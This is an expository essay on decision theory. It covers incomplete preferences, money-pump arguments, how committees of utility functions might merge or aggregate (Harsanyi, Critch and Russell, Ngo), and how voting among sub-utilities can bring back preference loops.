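*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) uses the set of functions to describe how an agent might work. Its example agent prefers any topping to plain cheese pizza, and prefers pepperoni and mushroom together to either alone. Between pepperoni and mushroom, it keeps whichever it has. The agent behaves like a committee of two, in which one member wants pepperoni whatever else is on the pizza and the other wants mushroom. The committee accepts a change only if neither member objects. Neither objects to adding a topping, but one of them objects to any swap between pepperoni and mushroom.

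Nobody can take this committee's money by leading it through a loop of trades, because each trade it accepts leaves every member at least as well off as before. If a series of trades ended with the original pizza and less money, any member who cares about money would be worse off, so that member would have objected to one of the trades.

The order dimension of a set of preferences is the smallest number of members a committee needs to reproduce them. For the four pizzas, it is two. A third topping makes eight pizzas possible, and the committee needs three members if the agent always wants more toppings and can't trade one off against another. Many gaps don't always require many members. If an agent can't compare any two of a hundred paintings, two members can represent its preferences by ranking the paintings in opposite orders. A finite set of options always needs only finitely many members,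 but an infinite set may need infinitely many.

The committee's members need not correspond to anything inside the agent. Two utility functions represent the collector in the table above, while the general construction would give her three, one for each option. Her behaviour fits both sets equally well. The committee is therefore primarily an as-if description, like the single utility function, and evidence for real internal members must come from something other than the agent's preferences.

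### Markets with a history

The committee model also helps describe agents whose choices depend on their past. Wentworth's main example is a financial market, a standard model of a system that is hard to exploit. In general, no single utility function describes a market's behaviour, which economists call the nonexistence of a representative agent.

The distribution of wealth among traders affects what the market does, but prices alone don't reveal it. Suppose a market has only two investors, one cautious and one bold. After several good years for risky assets, the bold investor owns most of the wealth, and the market as a whole takes more risk. Prices may later return to their old level while the wealth stays with the bold investor. An observer who sees only prices would then see the market make different choices in what looks like the same situation.

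The market has no preference between two distributions of wealth because moving from one to the other would make some trader poorer, and that trader would not agree. So the history-dependence appears as a lack of preference between full states of the market, which include who owns what.

Wentworth generalises this by splitting states. Suppose someone prefers New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. Wentworth treats "New York after Washington" and "New York after Philadelphia" as separate states, with no route from one to the other. A committee can then represent the preferences among these states.

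Adding hidden states to remove loops resembles redescribing the options, which could make the rule against loops empty. The market example avoids this problem because people can check independently who owns what. If a system has no known hidden variable, an observer who adds states until the loops disappear has learned little about it. Wentworth also left out uncertainty and described extending the result to it as wide open. The theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok covers gambles, but only for preferences at one moment, not preferences that change with a system's history.

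### Trading across a gap

A trader still seems able to exploit a gap. The collector owns the painting (A), and a trader offers her the piano for it. She doesn't prefer the painting to the piano, so she may agree. The trader then offers the painting back for the piano and a dollar, which would leave her with the painting and a dollar less (A⁻). She doesn't prefer the piano to A⁻, so she may agree again and end up with A⁻, although she could have kept A by not trading.

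If she decides by tossing a coin, she accepts each offer half the time. Each of the two swaps then takes two offers on average, so a patient trader earns a dollar for every four offers, or about $100 from 400 offers.

Mr. S.'s preferences required him to pay, but the collector's preferences only permit these trades. She could refuse either one without acting against any preference, so philosophers call this money pump non-forcing.

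The pizza committee avoids a preference loop by keeping what it has, because a member objects to the first swap. But this can make the committee miss out on gains. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) withdrew the claim that such a committee can avoid dominated strategies, because its members could gain by making contracts with one another.

Gustafsson tries to turn the permission to pay into a requirement. In an illustrative version of his scheme, the collector owns the painting and knows that she will get up to four offers, the first of which she accepts ending the dealing:

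1. Keep the painting and pay $1.
2. Keep the painting and pay $2.
3. Swap the painting for the piano.
4. Swap the painting for the piano and pay $1.

Refusing all four would leave her with the painting for free. As before, she reasons backwards, starting with the fourth offer, which she might accept or refuse because she can't rank the painting against the piano less a dollar. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with the piano less a dollar, which is worse than the piano, and could not bring her anything she prefers to the piano. Gustafsson adds a principle of precaution, under which an agent does not pass up a sure option if doing so might bring something worse and can't bring anything better. Following this principle, she would take the piano.

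At the second offer, she might choose either the painting less $2 or the piano. If she refuses the first offer, then, she might end up with the painting less $2, and she can't end up with anything she prefers to the painting less $1. So by the same principle, she accepts the first offer and pays the dollar.

The argument depends heavily on the principle of precaution, which is open to doubt. The collector makes the later choices herself, so she can decide not to make the bad ones. Gustafsson acknowledges that such principles look less plausible if the agent is sure it won't choose the worse outcome. The dispute is therefore about whether the collector can be sure of that without acting irrationally later.

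### Remembering rejected options

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a rule that would ensure the collector doesn't lose money: she should never choose an option she ranks below one she has already turned down. When she swaps the painting for the piano, she turns down A. She ranks A⁻ below A, so she refuses the second trade and keeps the piano. In Gustafsson's scheme, once she has refused to pay $1, she will also refuse to pay $2, and once she has refused the piano, she will also refuse the piano less a dollar. She ends up with the painting or the piano without paying anything.

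An agent can follow the rule without ever acting against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it knows what offers are coming. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between P and Q. An agent that looked ahead would have reached this choice only if at least one of the two was not worse than X. Say the rule excludes P because P is worse than X. The agent must then take Q, which would go against its preferences only if Q were worse than P. But then Q would also be worse than X, by transitivity, and the agent would not have reached this choice. The argument extends to longer lists of options.

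This puts the collector in a better position than Mr. S., whose resolution to refuse every offer meant keeping A at the last step even though he preferred C. She never has to give up something she prefers, because she uses her plan only to choose between options when she prefers neither.

The rule does conflict with decision-tree separability, because the painting she turned down still affects her choice even though she can no longer get it for free. Gustafsson's argument for completeness assumes separability, and anyone who accepts that principle has a reason to reject Thornley's rule.

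Thornley used the rule to support a broader claim, that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility or else pursue dominated strategies. Neither the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem nor Savage's theorem involves losses. Dutch book arguments, which construct bets that guarantee a loss, restrict an agent's probabilities but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies. It shows that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a positive chance, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

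Thornley traces the mistaken claim to a 2007 paper by Omohundro, which overlooked completeness and so assumed that avoiding loops guarantees a full ranking. Completeness also matters for transitivity, because Gustafsson's argument for full transitivity relies on it. His earlier argument against loops of strict preference does not rely on completeness.

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turns the idea of remembering past options into a formal choice rule and proves several theorems about it. At each point, the agent discards any plan it considers worse than another available plan, along with any plan it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. It picks freely from the rest, but avoids plans that were worse than another available plan at an earlier stage. The proofs require only that no loop of "at least as good as" judgements contains a strict preference, which is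 a weaker condition than full transitivity.

When there is no uncertainty, an agent that follows this rule and makes a new plan at every step never ends up with an outcome it ranks below another it could have had. The same holds when there are chance events, as long as their probabilities don't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Petersen can drop this condition if the agent uses backward induction, but also proves that backward induction is not enough without the memory clause.

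These results hold for decision trees of any finite size if the agent's underlying preferences stay the same. They show that an agent can have gaps in its preferences and still never follow a dominated plan. They don't settle whether the choice rule is rational by Gustafsson's standards, or whether any real agent would follow it.

### Does the rule fill the gaps?

One critic of Thornley's argument proposed exploiting gaps by swapping incomparable goods in whichever direction helps complete a money pump, since an agent with no preference has no reason to object. Thornley's rule gives the agent a reason, but a trader can still steer the collector toward the trade he wants. If he wants her painting, he can offer the piano for the painting plus a dollar, and she may accept because she has no preference between keeping the painting and making the trade. If the gap were wide enough, he could charge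 $100 instead.

She has lost nothing by her own ranking, so neither Thornley nor Petersen would call this exploitation. But the trader has still profited, and an agent that could put a price on both goods would have known whether to bargain. The rule limits how often the trader can do this. She has turned down the painting, so she won't take it back at a loss. If she swaps back on equal terms, she won't accept a worse offer for the piano than the one she gave up.

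A second objection is that the rule gives the agent the preferences it was missing. After swapping the painting for the piano, the collector will always choose B over A⁻, which seems no different from preferring B to A⁻. Thornley accepts that there is no difference if "prefers" just means "reliably chooses", but he replies that the agent fills its gaps one at a time, only as it meets the relevant choices. Its behaviour becomes complete only when, for every gap, it has turned down something better than one of the two options. That could take a very long time or never happen.

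Preference can also mean more than reliable choice. Someone who prefers the piano to A⁻ will normally also prefer a higher chance of the piano to a lower one, but the rule does not always require this. Suppose the collector has turned down A and must now choose among gambles that give the piano with probability p and A⁻ otherwise. In the table above, u₁ is 2 for A and 1 − p for the gamble, while u₂ is 1 for A and 2p for the gamble. u₁ always favours A, and u₂ favours A or is tied when p is at most one half, so the rule excludes those gambles. It permits all the others, so she may take a 60% chance of the piano when a 90% chance is available. If she had acquired a preference for the piano over A⁻, independence would require her to take the 90% chance.

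Petersen examines how far repeated choices can close the gaps. When the agent knows all its future options or can assign them probabilities, he and Eric Chen argue that no gap closes. They compare the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict what it will eat, but it could just as well have gone to the water. Petersen says this part is a conceptual argument, not a formal result.

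He does prove results for trees without chance events in which the agent discovers choices it had not foreseen. If the new choices involve no new options, no gaps close. If new options do appear, some gaps can close, but the agent can still choose freely among mutually incomparable options, provided it prefers no other option to any of them. The collector's rule closes the gap between the piano and A⁻, but not the one between the piano and the painting.

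Another of Petersen's theorems guarantees a minimum number of such options. It assumes that the agent can sort its options into classes, so that it can compare any two options within a class and no two from different classes. The pizza agent doesn't meet this condition, because it can compare plain cheese with pepperoni and with mushroom but can't compare pepperoni with mushroom. The collector doesn't meet it either if enough extra money would make her prefer the painting to the piano. The theorem therefore applies only when no bonus would let the agent compare options from different classes, which is probably less common than cases where a large enough bonus would.

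Wentworth objected that Petersen's argument about known choices only moves the problem to the start, because once the agent picks a plan, it acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen answered that one choice does not reveal a preference. An agent that picks the piano over the painting plus a dollar today might pick the painting plus a dollar tomorrow from the same options, and no fixed strict preference would predict both choices.

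When no risk is involved, the same agent can be described as having either one utility function or a set of them. It behaves as if it drew one ranking at random from those compatible with its preferences and then kept to it until the end of the decision problem. An observer who watches a single run sees behavior that fits one utility function, and must watch repeated runs to discover the set. Which description matters depends on the purpose. Thornley wants to use gaps in preferences to make AI systems safer, and Wentworth argues that how the agent acts once it has picked a plan is what matters for such a purpose.

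Other critics accept that gaps can be harmless but doubt that capable agents will keep them. They argue that for any agent with gaps, a designer could build a similarly capable one with complete preferences, which would be simpler because it would not need to remember rejected options. No theorem establishes whether training or competition would favour the simpler design. Filling the gaps also has a drawback, because the agent or its designer has to settle comparisons, such as the painting against the piano, that the agent's existing preferences leave open.

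## Whether a committee of utilities turns into one utility function

A committee whose members can each veto a trade is safe from loops but can pass up gains. Wentworth and Lorell argue that these missed gains give the members a reason to merge. If they are right, an agent with several utility functions will tend to end up with one.

### An agreement to stop vetoing

In *Why Not Subagents?*, John and David share a pizza and value the five possible toppings differently:

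| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

Now and then someone offers them a random topping in place of the one they have, and they swap only if both prefer the new one. They will swap cheese for anything, anything for sausage, and mushroom for pepperoni. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. The other man vetoes each swap in reverse. As with the collector, treating the gaps as ties would contradict a clear preference, in this case for pepperoni over mushroom, so no single utility function fits this pattern.

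The vetoes hurt both men, because both would like to go from mushroom to anchovy to pepperoni, but John blocks the first step and David blocks the second. So John offers to drop his veto if David drops his. Whether David should accept depends on how often each swap comes up.

Suppose they start with cheese and get two offers, each of which is pepperoni 60% of the time, mushroom 20% and anchovy 20%. This example omits sausage, which would change nothing important. They accept the first offer whatever it is. With the vetoes in place, the second offer changes their topping only if they hold mushroom and are offered pepperoni. They therefore end with mushroom 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of the time, anchovy 20% and pepperoni 72%.

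If both men give up their vetoes, mushroom turns into anchovy 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, and anchovy turns into pepperoni 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of the time. David loses his anchovy three times as often as he gains it, so the deal leaves him worse off. The two men can fix this by drawing lots before any offers arrive, so that David gives up his veto with a probability of one third. Anchovy then turns into pepperoni only 4% of the time, which exactly balances his gain.

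| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 20% | 72% | 2.12 | 2.52 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 4% | 12% | 84% | 2.08 | 2.72 |
| John gives up his, David gives up his with probability 1/3 | 4% | 20% | 76% | 2.16 | 2.56 |

In the last row, the chance of anchovy is the same as it was without an agreement, and four percentage points have moved from mushroom to pepperoni, which benefits both men. Whatever the outcome of the draw, one utility function now describes the pair. If David gives up his veto, pepperoni ranks above anchovy, and anchovy above mushroom. If he keeps it, anchovy and pepperoni remain unranked against each other, but both now rank above mushroom, so a utility function can treat them as tied.

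Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any case where a system prefers B to A and has no preference between C and either of them, as with the collector's two versions of the painting and the piano. C becomes more common the more often it replaces A, and rarer the more often B replaces it, so some pair of probabilities must leave C's frequency unchanged while moving some probability from A to B. Any system whose preferences don't fit a utility function contains this pattern, and so has a reason to change them.

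The paper lists several problems with its own argument. John and David consider only the topping in front of them when an offer arrives, but they consider all future offers when they make the agreement. This makes sense if a designer or someone else does the planning, or if evolution or machine-learning training shapes the preferences beforehand. If the two men plan ahead themselves, they will also value a topping for what they can trade it for later. When many vegetarians want to trade their sausage pizza for mushroom, even someone who dislikes mushroom should want some. Such values change as time runs out or as news about the vegetarians comes in, so John and David would need to agree on a whole policy rather than a fixed ranking. They must also agree on how likely the offers are. If they don't, there may be no probability that suits both, although they could bet on their disagreement.

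In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley argues that the loss comes from the short-sighted veto rule. An agent that has gaps in its preferences but plans ahead will see that anchovy leads to pepperoni, and it can take both steps without first filling those gaps. A short-sighted agent misses the pepperoni but never finds out, so the loss gives it no reason to change. The argument therefore applies only when a designer with foresight builds a short-sighted agent.

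Even such a designer needs to know which offers are likely. Suppose an agent must choose between A and B. Half the time, only an agent that chose B can later swap it for an improved A. The other half, only an agent that chose A can later swap it for an improved B. Whichever way the designer ranks A and B, the agent misses an improvement half the time.

The agreement also fails if one of the two swaps can never happen. For example, two castaways waiting for a boat with one free seat can't trade places after it leaves. Many important choices are irreversible in this way, and for them an agreement may not be able to recover anything lost to the vetoes. The argument is strongest for small, repeated trades whose frequencies a designer can measure, or that training can sample many times.

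### Harsanyi's theorem

An older theorem leads to a single function without any trades or vetoes. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, was writing about societies, but the mathematics applies equally to the parts of one agent. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the conditions as follows:

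- Each member's preferences over gambles satisfy the expected-utility axioms.
- The preferences of the whole satisfy them too.
- The whole respects unanimity. If every member finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the whole, and if some member also strictly prefers it, so does the whole.

When these conditions hold, the whole maximises a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

This can be shown with two members. Each gamble gives them a pair of expected utilities. If two gambles give the same pair, both members are indifferent between them, so the whole must be too. The whole's utility therefore depends only on the pair. If a coin toss decides between two gambles, the pair for this mixture lies halfway between the original pairs. Since the whole also obeys the axioms, its utility for the mixture lies halfway between its utilities for the originals. The same reasoning holds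 for mixtures in any other proportion, so the whole's utility must have the form w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ plus a constant. Because the whole respects unanimity, both weights can be chosen to be positive.

The theorem does not determine the weights, and because each member's utility scale is arbitrary, even "equal weights" has no meaning until someone fixes the scales. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes this point about economists who average utilities across a population. Harsanyi hoped to justify utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that a utility derived from choices between gambles need not measure well-being. Greaves answers that "well-being" was never precise enough to refer to a separate quantity that Harsanyi missed. The dispute matters little for a committee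 inside an agent, because the agent acts on a weighted sum whatever the utilities measure.

*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if the whole violates unanimity only slightly, its utility function is still close to a weighted sum.

Dropping completeness makes a bigger difference. The pizza committee respects unanimity but has no single utility function, because it violates Harsanyi's second condition. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon analyzed this case in 2015. As *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) explains, the whole then has a set of utility functions, each a weighted sum of the members' utilities. For a committee with full vetoes, the set contains two sums, one with all the weight on John and the other with all the weight on David. A less cautious committee might use every weight from 40% to 60%. It would accept a large gain for one member at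 a small loss to the other, and would have fewer gaps in its preferences.

Harsanyi's theorem therefore describes what a committee must look like if its preferences are complete, but it gives no reason why they should be complete. Wentworth and Lorell try to supply that reason with their agreement.

### What a weighted sum can choose

Suppose two members must choose among three options, which give them utilities of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). All three are Pareto-efficient, because switching from any one to another makes one member worse off. The option (4, 4) looks like a natural compromise.

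No weighted sum of the two members' utilities selects (4, 4). If the first member has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the three options score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. The first option beats (4, 4) whenever w is above 0.4, and the second beats it whenever w is below 0.6, so at least one of them beats it for every w.

The reason is visible on a graph that plots each option as a point, with the first member's utility on one axis and the second member's on the other. For given weights, all points with the same score lie on a straight line, and raising the score moves the line outwards. The maximiser picks the last option the line touches. The point (4, 4) lies below the segment joining the other two, so the line always passes it before reaching at least one of them. A compromise at (6, 6) would lie above the segment and would be chosen for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

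If the members can toss a coin, the weighted sum correctly rules out (4, 4). A fair toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives each of them 5 on average, so both prefer the toss. Random choices make every weighted average of the original points available, so the set of options has no dents in which an efficient point could lie. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) uses this geometry to show that every efficient policy maximises some weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. Without a coin, though, a committee can choose (4, 4) efficiently, even though no weighted sum would select it.

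Weights also fail to pick out a single outcome when the edge of the region is straight. At w = 0.5, the outcomes (10, 0) and (0, 10) and every lottery between them score 5, so the maximiser may toss the coin but has no reason to prefer doing so. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, lists this among the unsolved problems of his approach and suggests adjusting the utilities slightly so that the edge curves and each pair of weights picks out one point. He also points out that giving one member all the weight can be efficient, though nobody would call it fair. Efficiency narrows the choice to the edge of the region, but the members still have to bargain over which point on it to choose.

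### Members who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities in each gamble. Members of a real group, or parts of an agent trained on different data, may disagree about probabilities as well as utilities.

Dietrich (2021) illustrates the problem in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* with the example of two gentlemen considering a duel. The cautious one assigns a utility of 1 to winning and −5 to losing. The reckless one assigns 1 to winning and 0 to losing, since he doesn't mind dying. Both assign 0 to not fighting, and each is 85% sure that he would win. The duel's expected utility is 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10 for the cautious man and 0.85 for the reckless one, so both want to fight.

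A group agent formed by averaging the two men's utilities and probabilities has a utility of 0.5 if the cautious man wins and −2 if the reckless man wins, and it gives each result a probability of one half. The duel is therefore worth −0.75 to the group, so it refuses a fight that both members want.

A different averaging rule won't solve this. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation*, proved that when members differ enough in both their probabilities and their utilities, a committee that maximises expected utility and respects unanimity must let one member dictate in some form. Under the stronger version of unanimity that Harsanyi used, no such committee exists unless the members share either their probabilities or utilities. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) extends the impossibility to much more general preferences. Mongin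 later observed that some writers responded by giving up unanimity and others by giving up expected utility for the committee.

The duel suggests that unanimity is the weaker of the two. The gentlemen agree only because each thinks he will win, and at least one has misjudged the odds. In an article written in 1997 and published in 2016, Mongin calls this spurious unanimity and argues that a group has no duty to follow it.

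Dietrich accepts the point and requires the group to follow its members only when they have the same beliefs. He adds a requirement that earlier work had neglected. When everyone learns something new, the group must update by Bayes' rule, which means ruling out what has turned out false and keeping the relative odds of everything else. In the duel, the reckless man could win by being stronger or by having a better weapon. Averaging the two men's opinions gives a probability of 0.5 that the cautious man is stronger, 0.1 that the reckless man is stronger and 0.4 that the reckless man has the better weapon. Suppose both men learn that the reckless man doesn't have a better weapon. By Bayes' rule, the group should now favour the cautious man by 5 to 1, a probability of 0.83. But if the two men update their own opinions first and then average them, the probability is 0.72.

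A group whose opinion depends on the order of these steps can't stick to its plans, and a bettor can exploit it much as a trader exploits a preference loop. Dietrich proves that the only rules that avoid this problem add up utilities, as Harsanyi's rule does, but combine probabilities by multiplying them, as in a geometric average. For the duel, this gives 0.80 in either order. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) models agents made of smaller agents and combines their beliefs in the same way. In that model, a member benefits from joining only if its expected welfare under the group's beliefs is at least as high as under its own.

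Critch instead keeps unanimity even where beliefs differ, and gives up fixed weights. In an example he wrote with Russell, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

If the robot puts a fixed weight of more than two thirds on Alice's utility, it gives her the whole cake. If the weight is below one third, it gives the cake to Bob, and in between it cuts the cake in half, which is worth 20 to each. But Alice and Bob could tell the robot to give the cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this to sharing. No fixed weight produces this arrangement, even if the robot breaks ties by looking at the colour.

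Critch and Russell prove that an efficient agent must multiply each member's starting weight by the probability that member assigned to what the agent has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the ratio of their weights becomes 0.9 to 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 for cutting it in half. If the two had agreed about the colour, the ratio would have stayed the same, and the rule would have reduced to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

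The calculation has the same form as Bayes' rule, but it changes both whose predictions the agent trusts and whose wishes count. Critch suggests that a person who worked like this might experience the shift as discovering the answer to a moral question.

Such a robot behaves exactly as if it maximised one expected utility in a world with a hidden coin. The coin determines whether the world works as Alice thinks and her utility counts, or the world works as Bob thinks and his counts. No such coin exists, though, and an observer who looks for a fixed utility function over shares of cake will not find one. A single function reappears because the outcomes are described in more detail, as with the redescribed options in Broome's defence of transitivity.

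The bet has the same weakness as the duel. Alice gains from it only if the probability of red is above two thirds, and Bob only if it is below one third, so no shared probability makes it good for both. An observer who gives each colour an even chance would expect the bet to be worth 15 to each of them, less than the 20 they would get from sharing. So the theorem shows what the two should agree to if each insists on using their own beliefs to judge the deal. Anyone who sides with Mongin will doubt that the robot should let them. Critch and Russell assume that Alice and Bob already know each other's opinions and have chosen not to revise their own, which makes the disagreement more defensible but still leaves one of them badly wrong about the cake.

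### Fair chances

Suppose now that everyone agrees about the odds, and a parent has one indivisible toy and two children who want it equally. A weighted sum with equal weights assigns the same value to giving the toy to either child. By independence, it must also assign that value to tossing a coin. Many people think the coin toss is better, because it gives both children a chance.

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, raised this objection to Harsanyi's condition that the whole must satisfy the expected-utility axioms. Even if each child obeys independence, the parent still has a reason to break it, because fairness concerns how the chances are spread as well as who ends up with the toy.

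Harsanyi replied in 1975 that we owe higher standards of rationality to other people than to ourselves, so the axioms should apply to a group at least as strictly as to an individual. Sen did not accept that a higher standard of rationality means more independence. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) uses Harsanyi's reply against his own assumptions. If each person cares only about their own money, those assumptions force society to take exactly the same attitude to risk as its members do, so it cannot be more careful with their lives than they are themselves, even if it wants to be.

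*Rational Bargaining* (2026) defends independence with a case in which the only available randomising device destroys the toy with probability c and otherwise gives each child an even chance of getting it. If the toss has value in itself, and not just as a way to break a tie or keep a biased parent honest, the parent should accept some risk of destroying the toy to use the device. But even if the toy survives, one child ends up with it and the other without it, as would happen without a toss.

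A preference for fair chances also causes trouble over time. Once the coin has picked one child, the parent is about to give that child the toy for certain, which the parent likes less than tossing a coin. A parent who forgot the first toss would want another, and would pay for one again and again. A parent who remembers it can stop, because both children have had their chance. The same kind of memory protects Thornley's collector, and anyone who thinks only the future should count will object to relying on it in both cases.

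One could try to keep a single utility function by counting "after a fair toss" as part of the outcome. If the children care about having had a chance, their utilities will include it, and the parent's utility will again be a weighted sum of theirs. If only the parent cares, a single utility function may still represent the parent, but it won't be a weighted sum of the children's utilities.

### Agreements that members can break

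Every route to a merger described so far requires someone to accept a loss after the fact. When David has anchovy pizza and an offer of pepperoni arrives, he would do better to use the veto he gave up. Bob has no reason to honour the bet once he sees a red cake, and the loser of a coin toss would want another toss. Critch and Russell acknowledge that their contracts work only if the parties still uphold them after the implicit bets are settled.

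Finding out what the members want before they agree is also a problem. Critch notes that Alice can gain by exaggerating how well she would do without a deal, so that Bob concedes her a larger weight, and that both may misreport their beliefs. This kind of private information can prevent a trade that would benefit both sides. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, no voluntary trading scheme can, without outside subsidy, guarantee that every worthwhile sale takes place.

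These problems may be milder inside one agent than between people. A designer who writes two sub-utilities into a program can read them and fix their weights, so the parts can't lie or withdraw. The problems return if the parts form during training and pursue their own ends. Richard Ngo's theory of coalitional agency starts from that possibility.

In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo treats an agent's goals as subagents that know their situation and try to preserve themselves. The agent also has a drive to make its goals more systematic, which has to bargain with the goals it would reorganise. Outside incentives affect each goal's bargaining strength but don't determine the outcome. On this view, an agent ends up with one simple goal only in the extreme case where the drive to systematise overpowers everything else. Otherwise, even a crude early goal can keep some influence, as a childhood ambition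 can in an adult.

Ngo asks what would make internal agreements binding when nobody outside enforces them. Later versions of an agent will be cleverer than the earlier ones and will find some of the promises those versions made burdensome. He tentatively suggests that an agent that breaks its past self's commitments should expect its future self to do the same, so it may benefit from keeping them. He calls all of this speculative.

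In 2025 he argued more directly that merging into one maximiser is too inflexible. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in exact proportion to how much they get. A weighted sum of their utilities then has three possible results: Alice gets all the cake, Bob gets all of it, or the merged agent doesn't care who gets it and the smallest bribe can sway it. The merged agent can't prefer a coin toss or add a concern for fairness between its founders, and no part of it still represents Bob's interests.

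Ngo proposes that the members agree on a decision procedure that gives none of them a reason to cheat. For example, when one person cuts a cake and the other picks a piece, neither has to trust the other or reveal any utilities. Members could also divide up the decisions or take turns at random. For larger agents, he suggests that subagents bet on predictions in an internal market, bid for the right to carry out plans, and vote on values. He thinks such procedures will cope better with situations nobody foresaw during the bargaining, since people can't agree in advance on an outcome for every case. He admits that they are harder to reason about. A single maximiser does whatever it expects will best serve its goal, but a procedure may have no beliefs or goals of its own.

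Critics replied that the cake example is unfair to weighted sums. If Alice values cake in proportion to the amount she gets, she doesn't mind risk, and she should welcome an agent that gives all the cake to whichever person is cheaper to supply. If each person is equally likely to be cheaper to supply, she gets all the cake half the time. On average, this gives her slightly more than a fixed split would, because the merged agent never pays the higher cost. And if a second slice is worth less to each person than the first, an agent that maximizes an ordinary weighted sum will share the cake. Critch and Russell's robot does this, cutting the cake in half for any weight between one third and two thirds.

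Ngo accepts the arithmetic but disputes the conditions it assumes. An agreement to feed whoever is cheaper to feed gives both people an incentive to overstate their costs, and it collapses once one of them realises they will never be the cheaper one. An outsider could also skew the outcome, for example by selling the pair discounted pies on condition that Alice eats them.

Another reply is that two AI systems that merge would want a result that neither could improve on without hurting the other. Every such result maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, with at most one coin toss at the start to decide which. These results lie on the edge of the region, so any procedure that misses the edge gives both systems less than they could have had. This argument holds if the two have the same beliefs, can make binding promises, and can consider every policy open to them. Ngo's procedures are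 meant for agents that meet none of these conditions, and for them the best result on the graph may be unreachable. Nobody has yet proved which procedures such agents would choose, or how close to the edge they would get.

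## How voting and other rules among competing utilities can bring loops back

Ngo suggests that the parts of an agent could vote on values. But a vote can give the whole agent a preference loop even if every part has a consistent ranking.

Suppose an agent has three sub-utilities that rank three options as ABC, BCA and CAB. Give each sub-utility's favourite 2 points, its second choice 1 and its last choice 0:

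| Option | First sub-utility (ABC) | Second (BCA) | Third (CAB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Under majority vote, A beats B because the first and third sub-utilities prefer it. B beats C because the first and second prefer it, and C beats A because the second and third do. The agent's preferences therefore form a loop, and a money pump works on it as it does on Mr. S. Voting in rounds would produce a winner, but the winner depends on the order of the votes. C wins if the first vote is between A and B, and A wins if it is between B and C.

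Requiring unanimity avoids the loop but doesn't rank any of the options here, because the sub-utilities disagree about every pair. A weighted sum gives each option one number, so it can't loop either. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, A scores 1.2, B 1.1 and C 0.7. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, B comes first with 1.2 and A drops to 1.0, while equal weights leave all three tied.

### Choosing a spouse by majority

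The mathematician Kenneth May thought that something like this vote happens inside individual people. His paper *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954) reported an experiment in which 62 college students chose between hypothetical marriage partners x, y and z. From highest to lowest, the partners ranked x, y, z in intelligence; y, z, x in beauty; and z, x, y in wealth. The students saw the partners only in pairs, at different times, and had to pick one from each pair.

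Seventeen students, or 27%, chose x over y, y over z and z over x. May's explanation was that they picked whichever partner was better on two of the three criteria.

Because the students couldn't declare a tie, some may have guessed. If all of them had guessed every time, about a quarter would have produced a loop, so guessing alone could explain the 27%. But about half of those loops would have run in each direction, and all 17 ran in the direction that majority vote predicts. Guessing would produce that result less than once in 100,000 times. The other 45 students had no loop, so majority vote among criteria describes at most some people's choices.

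The possible outcomes of lotteries can also serve as the votes. Suppose three lotteries each have three equally likely prizes: 2, 4 or 9 for the first, 1, 6 or 8 for the second, and 3, 5 or 7 for the third. All three pay 5 on average. But in independent draws, the first has a five in nine chance of paying more than the second, as does the second against the third and the third against the first. Someone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore have a preference loop. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries on this principle and found that loops could be the most common pattern among their subjects, even after they considered explanations based on random error.

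### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the trouble isn't specific to majority vote. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of sub-utilities, and a rule must turn any combination of their rankings into a complete and transitive ranking for the agent. Arrow's theorem says that no such rule meets all of these conditions:

- If every sub-utility prefers A to B, so does the agent.
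- The agent's ranking of A and B depends only on how the sub-utilities rank those two options.
- No single sub-utility always gets its way.

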